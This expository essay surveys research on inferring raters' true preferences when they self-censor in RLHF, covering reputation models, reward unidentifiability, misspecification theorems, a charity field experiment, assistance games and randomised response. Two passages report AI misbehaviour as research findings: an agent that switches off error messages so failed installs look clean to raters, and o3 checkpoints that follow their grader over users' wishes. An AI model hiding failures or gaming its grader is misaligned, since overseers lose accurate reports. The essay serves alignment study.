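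Whether an unbiased adviser stays honest depends on how much she cares about future decisions. When there is one more decision to come and a biased adviser cares equally about both, Morris's formulas imply that an unbiased adviser with these numbers will be honest until the next decision matters to her about 12 times as much as the current one. Beyond that, she sometimes suppresses her evidence against the policy. Morris proves that if the next decision matters enough, the current advice carries no information. The more often unbiased advisers recommend the policy, the worse it looks to oppose it, until even biased advisers see no point in doing so.

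Game theorists call it pooling when people with different private information behave the same way. If everyone recommends the policy, those with evidence against it all hide that evidence ($h=1$) and nobody pretends to have any ($f=0$).

An RLHF rater may be in a similar position, since her employer's opinion of her could affect all her future work. Morris's result about the current advice doesn't depend on why the adviser cares about her reputation, so it would apply to a rater who only wants to keep her job.

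It does depend on other assumptions, including that the policy maker knows which way a biased adviser would lean. If biased advisers were equally likely to lean either way, and there were only two possible messages, an unbiased adviser could be honest without looking biased. She might also speak up if she valued honesty for its own sake, as people do in Kuran's theory, or if she could prove what evidence she had seen. The surveys described earlier mostly found partial hiding, so complete pooling is probably the exception. It is most likely where one answer is clearly the safe one and giving it has little downside.

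### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an AI can't resolve these ambiguities by favouring the simplest explanation of what people do. They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns those values into acts. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes, and it could contain self-censorship too. They assume that the AI already knows what she would do in every situation, so observing her further can't help.

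Every possible reward function fits. For each one there is a planner that produces her actual behaviour, such as a planner that ignores the reward function altogether. This seems like an explanation that a preference for simplicity should eliminate. But Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and three absurd explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

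- She values nothing and just behaves as she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the act with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these absurd explanations consists of a description of her behaviour and a few lines of code. Any explanation that fits, including the true one, also contains a description of her behaviour, since applying its planner to its reward function produces that behaviour. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the absurd ones.

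Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing both parts of an explanation barely changes its length. For example, the explanation that a person likes honest answers and usually acts on that preference is about as short as the explanation that she dislikes them and usually acts against her preference. The choice between the honest group and the group of liars is a specific case of this problem.

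The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code. This assumption seems mild, because ordinary languages meet it. It is needed because in a contrived language the true explanation could be a single character long, and a simplicity prior would favour it. Even in a reasonable language, the prior would give somewhat different probabilities to explanations of slightly different lengths. But these differences depend on the language and could favour the reversed values as easily as the true ones.

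Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a true account has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so an account of someone's values has to include judgements that her behaviour doesn't settle. If the conjecture is false, the true explanation is the same length as the absurd ones, and the result about reversed values still holds.

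The argument also considers only people's behavior, and other evidence might help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Someone who could examine her reasoning might be able to tell which it was, but only if they knew what each part of it represented.

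People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore hope that an AI with "some minimal assumptions" and enough data could infer the rest. This is plausible, and for self-censorship one of the assumptions is very weak. If people who support something are more likely than its opponents to say so, then $h+f$ is below 1, which rules out the group of liars. But the AI still can't tell how many supporters hide their view, so it can't choose between 40%, 60% and 80%. Choosing requires a more specific assumption, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that even slight errors in such assumptions can badly distort the inferred values.

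Even observing people in front of every possible audience wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that manipulates a person into acting differently. The machine may have overridden her values, which stayed the same, or she may be rational throughout and want different things when manipulated. Her behaviour fits both explanations equally well. The same two explanations apply to a rater who chooses answer A only when her supervisor is watching. Calling this self-censorship assumes that her preference between the answers doesn't depend on who is in the room.

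### When raters see only part of what an AI did

Honest raters can leave a similar ambiguity. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of an AI's work. In one example, an AI agent installs software while the rater sees a log of its output. The agent can turn off error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's feedback as a judgement of what happened, but she can judge only what she believes happened. If she isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, the agent learns to hide errors.

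Lang and colleagues then asked what an AI could learn if it knew exactly what the rater believed after seeing each log. Some of her values may still stay hidden. A successful installation looks the same to her whether error messages were on or off, so the AI can infer from her choices only an average of the two values, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. Suppose she thinks the messages were on with probability 0.75, and her choices show that a successful log is worth 3 to her. Success could be worth 4 with messages on and 0 with messages off, since 0.75 × 4 = 3, or 0 with messages on and 12 with messages off, since 0.25 × 12 = 3. An AI that settled on 0 and 12 would always turn off the messages.

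They prove exactly how much remains unknown. Let $G$ be the list of true values of everything the AI might do, and let $B$ be the table of the rater's beliefs, so that $BG$ lists how good each observation looks to her. A different list of values $\tilde G$ fits all her choices if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad BG'=0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a list that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity. In the example above, $G'$ is −4 with messages on and +12 with messages off, and the rater's beliefs average these to zero.

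A known structure in people's values can sometimes remove the ambiguity by making up for missing information about what they saw. In another example, the agent can install a package quietly or produce a long log that the rater dislikes. Her beliefs alone leave one combination of values undetermined. But the total value of a run must be the sum of the rewards for its steps, and no set of rewards produces that combination, so her choices determine all the values up to a constant.

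In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a method that used an exact table of the simulated rater's beliefs found it in three. In one of these three, the theory still predicted some ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. It is unrealistic to expect to know a human rater's beliefs this exactly.

Similar mathematics applies to self-censorship, although here the rater sees the answer and misstates her opinion of it. The reporting model replaces the belief table, and any difference in private preferences that doesn't change the reports remains part of the ambiguity. When $h+f=1$, no difference in private support changes the reports.

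*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the approach more realistic by modeling beliefs about a limited number of features, since people don't form beliefs about every detail of what an AI did. In one example, a rater judges computer code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four pieces of code she sees contains a vulnerability, and she misses it. Her scores therefore don't reveal how she values vulnerabilities, and an AI could conclude that she likes them.

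Showing her one more piece of code, with a vulnerability that she notices, solves the problem. Suppose she gives 3 to the code whose vulnerability she missed, because she thinks it is valid and has no vulnerability. She then gives −7 to valid code with a vulnerability she notices. The AI can work out from the difference that a vulnerability is worth −10 to her. If it also knows that she missed the first vulnerability, it can correct her score of 3 to −7.

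Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the AI can reproduce the true features of everything it might do by adding, subtracting and scaling the features the rater believes she has seen. Instead of an exact model of her beliefs, the AI can use a broader one, as long as it can represent everything the exact model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from an existing large AI model, but the paper is theoretical.

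For a self-censoring rater, the equivalent of the extra piece of code is a situation in which her private preference affects what she reports.

### Changing the audience

A developer can create such situations by varying who sees the reports. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 40% of the time when their choices are public. The developer then halves the exposure, for instance by showing each choice to half as many colleagues, and A's share rises to 55%. One simple reporting model is

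$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=a-b\,e,$$

where $y$ is A's share, $e$ is the exposure (1 in public and 0 in private), $a$ represents the private preference and $b$ the strength of the pressure. The left side is the log-odds of choosing A.

The log-odds are −0.41 in public and 0.20 at half exposure, so halving the exposure raised them by 0.61. Removing the other half should raise them by another 0.61, to 0.81, which corresponds to a private share of about 69%. The developer gets this estimate without ever having to convince the raters that they have complete privacy. It relies on several assumptions:

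- The raters' private preferences don't depend on who is watching.
- The pressure on the log-odds is proportional to exposure, all the way down to zero.
- The raters believe what the developer tells them about the audience, and half the audience feels half as exposing.
- The two groups of raters are alike, which random assignment ensures on average.
- The audience doesn't affect who answers or how carefully they think.

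The estimate is sensitive to the second of these. If the pressure is proportional to the square root of exposure, so that the first few observers matter most, the same two results imply a private share of 84%. If it is proportional to the square of exposure, they imply 60%. Testing a third audience could help to decide between these models, but it would take a lot of data because their predictions are close. At a quarter of full exposure, the linear model predicts a share of 62%, the square-root model 65% and the square model 59%. Even if the linear model is correct, sampling error with 400 independent choices per audience gives a 95% interval of about 59% to 78% around the estimate of 69%.

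A weaker conclusion needs no formula. If an audience can only discourage people from choosing A, then A's private share is at least 55%, so most raters privately prefer A even though the public results favoured B.

Varying the audience can also fail to reveal self-censorship. If an audience half the size still frightens every rater into giving the safe answer, the share of safe answers doesn't change, and a developer could mistake this for honesty. The same applies if raters don't believe the audience is smaller.

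### A field experiment on charitable giving

A donation to someone collecting at the door is ambiguous in the same way as a public rating. The donor may want to help the charity, or may just find it hard to say no. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) separated these motives by letting people avoid the collector. In 2008, collectors visited 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of a local children's hospital or an unfamiliar out-of-state research centre. Some households had no warning. Others received a flyer the day before with the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

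A warning should increase donations from people who like giving, because they would try to be at home for the collector, and reduce donations from people who give only under pressure, because they would stay away. Without a flyer, about 41% of households opened the door. The flyer lowered this by about 4 percentage points, and the flyer with the box by about 10. Only the flyer with the box significantly reduced the share of households that gave, by about 2 percentage points from a baseline of 7% for the hospital and 5% for the research centre. Almost all of the reduction was in donations of $10 or less.

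The plain flyer had almost no effect on how many people gave. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to two effects that roughly cancelled out, as generous people made sure to be home and reluctant donors made sure to be out. The box made it much easier to avoid the collector, so it mainly affected the reluctant donors. A single change of audience can therefore hide the effect of pressure if it also changes who responds.

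People who wanted to give but disliked talking to a collector could have donated by post or online, but only one household did. If the flyer had made the charities look less deserving, large donations would probably have fallen too, but they held up.

To estimate how strong the pressure was, DellaVigna and colleagues ran a companion experiment that offered households different payments for completing a survey. This showed how readily people change their plans to meet or avoid a visitor. Combining the two experiments, they estimate that refusing to donate to the hospital felt as bad as losing $3.75, and refusing the research centre as bad as losing $1.44, although the second estimate was only marginally significant. They also estimate that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the collector. A version of their model without social pressure fitted the data more than four times worse.

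The evidence for pressure is stronger than the evidence for these exact figures. The dollar estimates assume that everyone feels the same pressure and that a donation of $10 removes it. The reduction in donations appears only after an adjustment for differences between collectors, dates and places, which was necessary because the researchers didn't run every version of the visit throughout the study. In the raw data, households were more likely to give to the hospital if their flyer had a box (7.9%) than if they had no flyer (6.8%). The fall in the number of people opening the door appears in the raw data for both charities.

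## How well learners do when they model the human's errors

An AI that corrects for self-censorship will use a reporting model that is at best roughly right. Similarly, DellaVigna and colleagues had to assume that every household feels the same pressure to give. How much this matters depends on how errors in the model affect the inferred preferences. If a slightly wrong model always gave slightly wrong preferences, researchers could expect each improvement to the model to produce a better AI.

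### When a small error stays small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. In both, a learner watches a person act and picks the reward parameter $\theta$ that makes her actions most probable under its model of her. The model's error is the KL divergence between the actual distribution of her actions and the distribution the model predicts.

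The discouraging theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit and the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the inferred $\theta$ is far from that person's true $\theta$, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

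Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She likes high numbers if $\theta$ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. She picks 1, so the learner infers a high $\theta$. But suppose that people with a $\theta$ below 0.001 greatly overrate numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so small that this quirk hardly changes their behaviour overall, but it makes picking 1 evidence of a low $\theta$ instead of a high one. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect the exact actions the learner happens to observe.

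The encouraging theorem rules out such quirks by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in $\theta$. This means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. An action that becomes less likely as $\theta$ rises can't become more likely again later. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

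where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the behaviour that the model predicts for someone with her true $\theta^*$.

This guarantee can hold even when the AI learns the wrong preference. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters privately prefer answer B, a lead of 0.41. If a tenth of the 60 pick A instead, an AI that takes the reports at face value infers a lead of 0.16. Its error is 0.25, within the theorem's bound of 0.27 if the lead must lie between −1 and 1. If half of the 60 pick A, the AI infers −0.85, as before, and wrongly concludes that the raters prefer A. Its error is 1.25, still within the bound, which is now 1.37.

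As with the false labels described earlier, a low average error can also hide a large error on one sensitive topic.

### Strong opinions that people hide best

Self-censorship can also break the log-concavity assumption. In a workplace where mild criticism is normal but people with strong objections fear for their jobs, contented staff might criticise a policy in 10% of their answers and mildly unhappy staff in 50%. Very unhappy staff might do so in only 10%, because they worry that any complaint will reveal how they feel. The probability of an uncritical answer therefore falls and then rises as unhappiness grows. Hong and colleagues give an example with the same shape, in which moving up on a small grid is the best action at both ends of $\theta$'s range but not in the middle.

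A more accurate model of the human doesn't restore the guarantee. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the human's behaviour and the model, but with unlimited data the inequality needs it only for the model. The inferred $\tilde\theta$ fits the reports better than $\theta^*$ by at most the divergence, and the model's curvature turns this limit on the fit into a limit on the distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$. The inequality therefore holds for an AI using Bradley-Terry however people behave, though the divergence may be large. An AI that knows the three percentages has no divergence, but the inequality no longer covers it because its model isn't log-concave.

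Suppose this second AI considers the three states of mind equally likely and then receives one uncritical answer. It now assigns a probability of 39% to contented, 22% to mildly unhappy and 39% to very unhappy. Further answers from the same person could rule out mildly unhappy, but they would never distinguish contented from very unhappy, even though the AI's reporting model is perfect.

### Tests with simulated and real mistakes

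Hong and colleagues used three small gridworlds to test how errors in a learner's model of a person affect what it infers. A simulated person could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer waypoint with a smaller reward, and 30% of moves went astray. Some of these simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The learner knew about neither bias and had to infer how much the goal was worth. The error in its estimate grew no faster than the error in its model. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker, because the formula for misjudged slips only limits the divergence to a multiple of the misjudgement, and that multiple is at least 75,000.

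Hong and colleagues got similar results in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a craft onto a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the way the craft flew. Ten people played a simplified version. They misjudged gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then gave the learner a series of models of the player, ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the learner located the pad.

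This is good evidence that ordinary clumsiness doesn't ruin the inference. But the models in the series moved straight towards the truth, and someone modelling self-censorship may not know which direction that is. The players were also trying to land on the pad, so even their failed attempts pointed roughly towards it.

### Which wrong models still give the right answer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. A learner that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. A Boltzmann learner infers a reward function with the right best actions if and only if the person's most likely action in each situation is also the best one for them. To rank all courses of action correctly, though, it can be wrong only about $\beta$, which measures how reliably the person picks the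 better option.

Suppose a rater picks answer B 90% of the time in private but only 55% of the time when her supervisor is watching. From the watched choices, a Boltzmann learner still concludes that she prefers B, but it estimates that she values B more by only 0.20, when the true difference is 2.20. It would therefore give up at most 0.20 in value to get her the answer she wants. If the supervisor's presence lowers the rate to 45%, the learner concludes that she prefers the other answer.

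Skalse and Abate also found that most models give no guarantee if the AI is wrong about how much a person discounts later rewards or about what her actions lead to. In 2023 they presumed that a nearly correct discount would give nearly correct results. Their 2024 paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this false for their measure of distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1. However small the error in the discount, the learned reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, and two reward functions that far apart have little in common.

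The 2024 paper also proves that no continuous model, including Boltzmann rationality, is safe against arbitrary small changes in behaviour. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result because the two papers measure error differently. Suppose 51% of raters privately prefer B and 3% of those pick A instead. B's share of the reports is then 49.5%, and its inferred lead changes from 0.04 to −0.02. By Hong and colleagues' measure, this is a trivial error of 0.06. The 2024 paper's measure compares only the direction of the preference, which has reversed, so the error is as large as it can be.

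Skalse and Abate note that their proof shows a problem only for people who are almost indifferent, and they expect such cases to be rare. However, raters comparing two competent chatbot answers may often be almost indifferent. A mistake about one such pair does little harm, but training can turn a slight preference into a consistent habit in the model.

### Fewer options than the AI thinks

Jeon and colleagues warned that a wrong guess about a person's options can distort inferences about what that person wants. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) measured the size of this effect in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

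In their experiments, a simulated person showed a robot the best path available to her across a grid with lava, and the robot had the wrong idea of which paths were available. Freedman and colleagues compared the robot's later performance with that of a robot that knew her real options. In every type of error they tested, the median loss was zero, so the mistake often didn't matter. The averages differed a great deal:

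| What the robot got wrong | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| It added some options and missed others, but the best path was open to her | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| It only added options, including the best path, which was closed to her | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| It added some options, including the best path, and missed others | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The worst losses arise when the person picks the best option available to her, but it is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. In one example, she could only choose between two long paths through lava, and she picked the slightly better one. The robot assumed she had turned down several shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred that she liked both lava and long walks.

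Self-censoring raters could easily end up in this position. Suppose a rater finds an answer insulting but feels able to say only "fine" or "a bit long". She says "a bit long", the harsher of the two. If the AI models her as choosing between "a bit long" and "insulting", it treats her comment as the milder option and infers that she didn't mind the answer much. It then counts her objection in favour of what it was doing, as with the sign error in Carey's example.

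Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should overestimate a person's options rather than underestimate them, which makes the worst type of error less likely. For a self-censoring rater, this would reduce the damage but not remove it. The AI would correctly include "fine" among the rater's options, but it would still wrongly include "insulting".

### Learning the errors from data

Designers could also let the AI learn how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI can't do this from behaviour alone, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues added assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either she is close to optimal or the AI already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

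When the AI knows her goals in some tasks, it can first train a neural network on those tasks to predict her behaviour from her goals. It then holds the network fixed and searches for the goals that best explain her behaviour in the other tasks. Shah and colleagues tried both approaches on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the bias gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network could only plan approximately, and the resulting errors far outweighed this benefit, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need to combine data with what psychologists know about human biases.

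Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so that obstacle may be much smaller now. The assumptions are harder to satisfy for self-censorship. A developer might learn from a trustworthy secret ballot that a fifth of one policy's supporters hide their view. If 40% of people publicly support a second policy, applying that rate gives private support of 50%, but the true figure is 80% if half of its supporters hide their view. Misreporting rates differ greatly between topics, as the answers checked against records showed, so a rate learned on one question may be badly wrong for another.

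Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner with the right model of a person's irrationality can sometimes infer more about her preferences from her behaviour than it could if she were rational. In one example, a person near a hole can go for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her move doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so her move does show her preference. Chan and colleagues also found that a learner with the wrong model of a bias can make large errors.

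Silence can be informative in the same way. If 60 of 100 raters prefer B and 30 of those 60 skip the question, an AI that knows that only B's supporters skip can work out every rater's opinion. If the 30 pick A instead, an AI that knows that half of B's supporters do this can work out the group's true split, but not which of the 70 raters who picked A were sincere.

### Tact, and beliefs about the AI

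Models of polite speech are probably the closest anyone has come to inferring an opinion that a speaker has softened for an audience. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (2020), Yoon, Tessler and colleagues model a speaker who wants to be informative, to be kind and to make a good impression. A model that included all three goals predicted people's choice of words better than models that included only some of them.

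A listener can use such a model to infer how good something was from what a speaker says about it, as the host in the dinner example did with "very nice". This works even if the listener doesn't know how tactful the speaker is. Suppose a colleague says that a talk was "not bad", and good and bad talks are equally common. Blunt speakers say this about 10% of talks of either kind, so if the colleague is blunt, the chance that the talk was bad stays at 50%. Kind speakers say it about 10% of good talks and 90% of bad ones, so if the colleague is kind, the chance rises to 90%. If half of all speakers are kind and the listener doesn't know which type the colleague is, the chance is 83%.

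Modelling politeness works because a tactful speaker still wants the listener to learn something. A self-censor may want to hide what she thinks. Once she realises that people hear "not bad" as criticism, she has a reason to say "great", and the remark stops being informative. A model of politeness could therefore correct for tact and still miss self-censorship.

Raters' answers also depend on what they think the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater should prefer the cliff road if she trusts the car to drive perfectly, and the inland road if she expects it to make mistakes. If she overestimates the car, it learns to take the cliff road even though it can't handle it.

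Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people really rate this way by showing some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

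In a simulated gridworld, the trained agent usually did best when the rater's beliefs about its abilities were accurate. But when the agent made a random move 10% of the time, it did better with a rater who assumed no random moves than with one who assumed the correct rate.

An AI that explained every gap between these raters' ratings and their values as self-censorship would misread them, because none of them was hiding anything. A cautious rating may reflect low expectations of the AI instead of pressure from an audience. The AI therefore has to fit a model of what raters believe alongside its model of self-censorship.

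### An assistance game in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when they had a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct block placed or removed and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

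AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. In those games the program is given the rules and the scoring, but when it helps a person build a house, the next state depends on what she does and the score depends on her hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict her next action and which block belongs at each location, and it uses these predictions to search for a helpful move. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't separate prediction from action, built at most 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the simulated person's work from 200 block placements and removals to 158.

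The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. The table shows four of them, and lower prediction error is better. For comparison, real people had built 80% of the house after ten minutes.

| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people's actions | House built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
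| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded play | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |

The first of these, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, was the worst at predicting what people did. Imitation predicted well but built slowly, because small errors accumulated. The combination came closest to real people overall and seemed to produce the best assistants. It needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

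Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble common AI training methods. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, like an autocomplete tool for programmers. The other received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the supervised stage before RLHF. When the combined model simulated the person, these two assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. The researchers did not include a full RLHF comparison because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

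In the user study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the supervised assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the supervised assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, since it would remove the other wrong blocks of the same kind after someone removed one or two.

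This is strong evidence that an AI can stay uncertain about a complicated goal and still be useful. But in this study and the other tests described here, the human had no motive to hide the goal. The builders received a plan from the researchers, wanted the assistant to work it out and lost nothing by revealing it. The training program also had access to every plan, so it could score the network's guesses. Developers have no comparable record of people's private opinions.

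Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. Asking questions would then help the chatbot, and it would not be rewarded for fooling the user. But the simulated user would censor itself only if its designers built that in, which would require a realistic reporting model.

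### What theory adds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies an assistance game with many rounds, where the human's preference can change between rounds. With just ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of strategies, which is too many to try.

The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee. Over time, the human and the assistant together earn on average at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The pair learns faster if they start with a shared code for turning the human's actions into instructions.

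The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, and it requires the assistant to see the true reward after every round. The second condition removes most of the problem of self-censorship. In practice, the assistant would probably have to ask the human how satisfied she was, and she could censor that answer as well.

Another theoretical paper from July, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, shows how much an assistant can gain by assuming that people act in order to inform it. A person and a robot each have one block left to place. Both blocks go at the side under plan 1, while plan 2 needs one at the side and one on top. The robot starts out giving plan 1 a 20% chance. If the person places her block at the side, a robot that thinks she is ignoring it raises this to only 33%, since the move fits both plans. It then ruins plan 1 by putting its own block on top, and she couldn't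 have prevented this with any move.

A robot reasons differently if it expects the human to signal her plan. With plan 2, she could have made her plan obvious by placing her block on top, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that she must have plan 1. It becomes certain after a single move. The proof assumes that she can signal any goal without losing anything.

That assumption fails when the human self-censors, and the more trusting robot then does worse. Suppose the human has plan 2 but doesn't want an onlooker to see her place a block on top, so she places it at the side. The first robot still thinks plan 2 is more likely and completes it correctly, while the more trusting robot is certain she has plan 1 and gets it wrong.

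### Knowing what people want and acting on it

In an assistance game, the AI's reward depends on the person's real goal, so a better guess about the goal leads to better help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what a grader approves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether a model follows what people want or what its grader approves when the two conflict. The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training followed the grader more.

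The experiment didn't involve self-censorship, but it suggests that a good reporting model may not be enough. If graders give the safe answer in public, a model trained on their approval could infer their private preferences and still give the safe answer, because that answer was rewarded.

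## Ways of collecting feedback that people have less reason to censor

A reporting model depends on assumptions about how many people hide their views and who they are. Developers could rely less on these assumptions by collecting feedback in ways that give people less to fear. Survey researchers have worked on such methods since at least the 1960s and have checked several against known outcomes.

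### Anonymity and self-administered questions

The easiest remedy is to let people answer alone on a screen and keep no record of who they are. This works only if they are hiding their views from other people and believe the promise of anonymity.

Removing the interviewer reduces misreporting, but often not by enough. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study by Kreuter and colleagues that asked university alumni about poor grades and checked their answers against the university's records. Alumni denied poor grades more often to a telephone interviewer than to an automated voice system or on a web form, but misreporting remained high even without an interviewer.

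Bursztyn and colleagues compare a guarantee of anonymity to "cheap talk", because it is easy to give and respondents can't verify it. People seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when researchers promise anonymity. But if researchers repeat the promise too insistently, people may infer that the question is dangerous and skip it or answer defensively. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend not drawing attention to the guarantee.

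A developer can make a stronger promise by never linking answers to people. Some researchers measure political opinions with online petitions that show them only how many people in each experimental group signed. Preference data could be collected similarly, because fitting a Bradley-Terry model requires only the number of times each answer beat each other answer. One system could record that a rater had finished her work and pay her, while another stored her choices without her name.

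If ratings were anonymous, the developer could no longer identify careless raters or give their answers less weight. It could recover some of that quality control by adding check questions with obvious answers and storing the responses to those under the rater's name. Anonymity also doesn't help when a rater censors her answers to protect her self-image, since she still sees them herself.

### Randomised response

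Randomised response protects people even if someone reads their answers. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* in 1965. Each person privately uses a spinner that picks one of two opposite statements, such as "I prefer answer B" and "I don't prefer answer B". She says only whether that statement is true of her. The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" but doesn't know which statement she is responding to.

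Let $\pi$ be the share of people who prefer B, and $p$ the chance that the spinner picks the first statement. A "yes" comes either from someone who prefers B and got the first statement, or from someone who doesn't and got the second. The share of "yes" answers is therefore

$$\lambda=\pi p+(1-\pi)(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{\lambda-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

If $p=0.7$ and 54% of people say "yes", the share who prefer B is (0.54 − 0.3)/0.4, or 60%. This is the earlier formula for private support with 30% of each side misreporting, but here the designer sets those rates, so nobody has to guess them.

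The noise makes the estimate less precise. With $n$ people, its variance is

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n(2p-1)^2}=\frac{0.54\times0.46}{0.16\,n}\approx\frac{1.55}{n}.$$

If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the estimate would have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4/$n$, or 0.24/$n$. Randomised response therefore needs about 6.5 times as many people for the same precision.

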